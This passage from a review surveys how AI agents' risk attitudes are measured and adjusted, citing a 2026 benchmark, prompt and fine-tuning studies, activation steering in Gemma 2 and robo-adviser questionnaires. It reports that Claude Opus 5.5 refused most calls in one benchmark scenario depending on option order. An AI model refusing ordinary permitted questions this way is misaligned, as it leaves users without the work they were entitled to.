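The proposal relies on self-reports being more stable than gambling tasks, which retest panels have since confirmed. Its weakness is that a rating doesn't determine an action. Two users who answer 3 and 4 get to the airport four and three hours early, respectively, but the one-hour difference doesn't follow from their answers. The developer chooses it, and must make similar choices for investments, insurance and restaurants. A weighting function would at least determine how much each risk counts from the same measurement, if the measurement were good enough.

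Ellis and Huang's results support part of Clatterbuck and colleagues' approach. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour coarse measures, and Ellis and Huang found that two choices worked as well as a person's instructions. Clatterbuck and colleagues also expected machine learning to do better than any fixed theory of risk, but Claude, working from the raw choices without a theory, did only about as well as the expected-utility model. A theory was therefore unnecessary here but did no harm.

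The comparison gave past choices an advantage over instructions, because the agents had to predict more lottery choices of the same kind. The result therefore seems to be only limited evidence against relying on what people say about themselves. A paragraph about how to choose between lotteries is also very different from a rating on a scale. The experiment did not test ratings or records of real conduct, or try to predict anything outside the laboratory. Because its choices were paid, it also does not answer the complaint about hypothetical choices, which an assistant would normally have to use when setting itself up for a new user. A direct test would collect a rating, some lottery choices and a booking history from the same people, and compare how well each predicts their next bookings.

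### What models do by default

Many users will give an assistant no information about their attitude to risk, so its choices for them will depend on the model's own habits. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these habits in nine language models, including several of that year's leading models. Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. A model that chooses the sure amount only when it is at least 10 tokens gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

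The certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models moved towards this value over time, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models' answers also varied less when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options.

Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the leading models. Its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not move at all. (The stability scores are spreads, so a higher number means a less stable model. One passage in the paper has this backwards and describes Opus 5 as the most stable.)

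Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but they more often based their choice on the story in the question instead. Among answers that chose the option with the higher average payoff, the share in which OpenAI's model ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Choosing by average payoff leaves out the user's attitude to risk, so this steadiness is not evidence that the model would represent the user well.

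Some models do become more cautious when they choose for a person. The table shows certainty equivalents for gambles worth 10 tokens on average.

| Model | Choosing for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
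| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36, 28% below the average payoff of $50. Kimi and Opus 5, at 20% to 22% below, are closer to that than the risk-neutral models are. If a user like the median student said nothing about risk, GPT-5.6 would gamble for her more often than she would herself. But many people are much bolder or more cautious than the median, and Kimi's choices would not match theirs either.

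A model's risk aversion at low stakes was a poor guide to its risk aversion at high stakes. With gambles that paid half or one and a half times their average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average was $10 but valued them about 8% below their average when it was $10 million. For Gemini and Opus 5, the discount rose from about 5% to about 15%. A 15% discount means treating a sure $8.5 million as equal to an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. A straight-line u with w(0.5) = 0.35 would produce this discount, and so would unweighted probabilities with a u slightly more curved than a logarithm. Because every gamble in the study had even odds, the results cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how a model would weight a 1% chance of disaster.

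Detailed scenarios raise another difficulty. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, but its explanations suggest that it often rejected the quantity on offer as a measure of value. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, writing that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. That explanation may not be the real cause of the choice, but if it is, caution about risk had little to do with it. In a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, it chose the sure return because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them, which is an argument about u.

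The comparison excludes Claude Opus 5.5 because too many of its calls ended in refusals. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, 89% of its calls ended in refusals when the prompt described the gamble first, compared with 1% when it described the sure option first.

### Changing a model's risk attitude

If a model's default level of caution does not suit a user, the simplest remedy is to tell the model how cautious to be. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, using neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. The aggressive and cautious prompts shifted all six models' answers in the intended direction, but by very different amounts.

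With a neutral prompt, an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 scored 25.6, which counts as average. An aggressive prompt raised the score to 42.2, and a cautious one lowered it to 14.7, close to the minimum of 13. The version without instruction training ranged only from 21.4 to 31.2. A user who describes herself as cautious may therefore get an extremely timid agent from one model and a mildly careful one from another. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts determine the direction of the change but not its size. Showing a model examples of the desired choices gave unstable results.

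Further training worked best. Wang and colleagues picked a target utility function, used it to generate choices between random lotteries, and trained the models to make the same choices. A developer could instead generate the choices from RDU with a user's own weighting function w, and the model would learn her weighting without anyone writing a reward function. It would also learn any errors in the measurement of w. The training choices would have to include rare outcomes, because otherwise the model would have to extrapolate from more common ones.

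Researchers can also change a model's risk attitude by altering its internal activity. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 make 3,000 choices between gambles with outcomes of $0, $50 and $100. They used these choices to estimate how strongly it favored each gamble, then found the pattern of internal activity that best predicted those estimates. Adding this pattern to the model's activity while it answered made it choose risky options more often, and subtracting the pattern made it choose them less often. A pattern taken from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on its choices.

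The method adjusts a model's attitude to risk with a single setting. Zhu and colleagues tested it on choices such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. Someone with inverse-S weighting would refuse the first gamble and accept the second, so an agent acting for her may need more caution for the first and less for the second. One setting can make a model generally more or less cautious, which is roughly what the height of w describes, but it cannot reproduce the shape of her curve. The best place in the network to apply the pattern also differed between choosing gambles and rating the riskiness of everyday events, so a developer who tuned the setting on lotteries would have to check it again for other tasks.

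### Automated investment advisers

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, have acted on measured risk attitudes for years. A client fills in an online questionnaire, and the software uses her answers to choose a mix of shares, bonds and cash. The Grable-Lytton scale, which Wang and colleagues gave their models, is one of the most widely used tests in financial planning. Each answer earns points for risk tolerance, and the total puts the person in one of five classes, from low to high.

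One of its questions asks what the person would take on a television game show:

- $1,000 in cash (1 point),
- a 50% chance of $5,000 (2 points),
- a 25% chance of $10,000 (3 points), or
- a 5% chance of $100,000 (4 points).

The last option has the highest average payoff, at $5,000, so a risk-neutral person chooses it and gets 4 points, the score for the greatest appetite for risk. So does someone with a straight-line u and Tversky and Kahneman's curve, who values it at about $13,000. But under the same curve, a 5% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about four times its probability, so she would pay a lot to avoid a rare loss. An adviser that read her 4 points as a tolerance for crashes would put too much of her money in shares. A pessimist with w(p) = p² would choose the 50% chance of $5,000 and get 2 points. Other questions in the test may correct such errors, but a total score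 does not show whether a client likes long shots, tolerates losses or does both.

Other advisers ask clients to choose a portfolio directly. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu from the brokerage Charles Schwab with three portfolios, holding 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. From 1970 to 2014, these would have returned 8.1%, 9.4% and 10.0% a year, with maximum losses of 14%, 32% and 44%. The client's choice is close to the decision the adviser has to make, which is an advantage over questions about game shows. But a client who picks the safest portfolio may be weighting a crash heavily, may need the money soon, or may believe that the next crash will be worse than past ones.

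Regulators require advisers to ask about risk but not to measure w. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice must find out the client's risk tolerance, ability to bear losses, goals, finances and experience. In the United States, registered advisers, including software-based ones, have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interest. An adviser can check a client's ability to bear losses against bank records, since it depends on her savings, income and obligations, but still relies on her answers to judge her risk tolerance.

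Two advisers that follow the same rules could therefore treat one client differently. In the retest panels, different self-report measures of risk-taking correlated at 0.41 on average. If scores on the two advisers' questionnaires correlated only that well, a client in the most risk-tolerant fifth on one would have about a 39% chance of being in the top fifth on the other. Two questionnaires about money should agree better, since many of the panels' measures covered different areas of life. But even a modest disagreement matters when it moves a client from a portfolio with 60% in shares to one with 80%.
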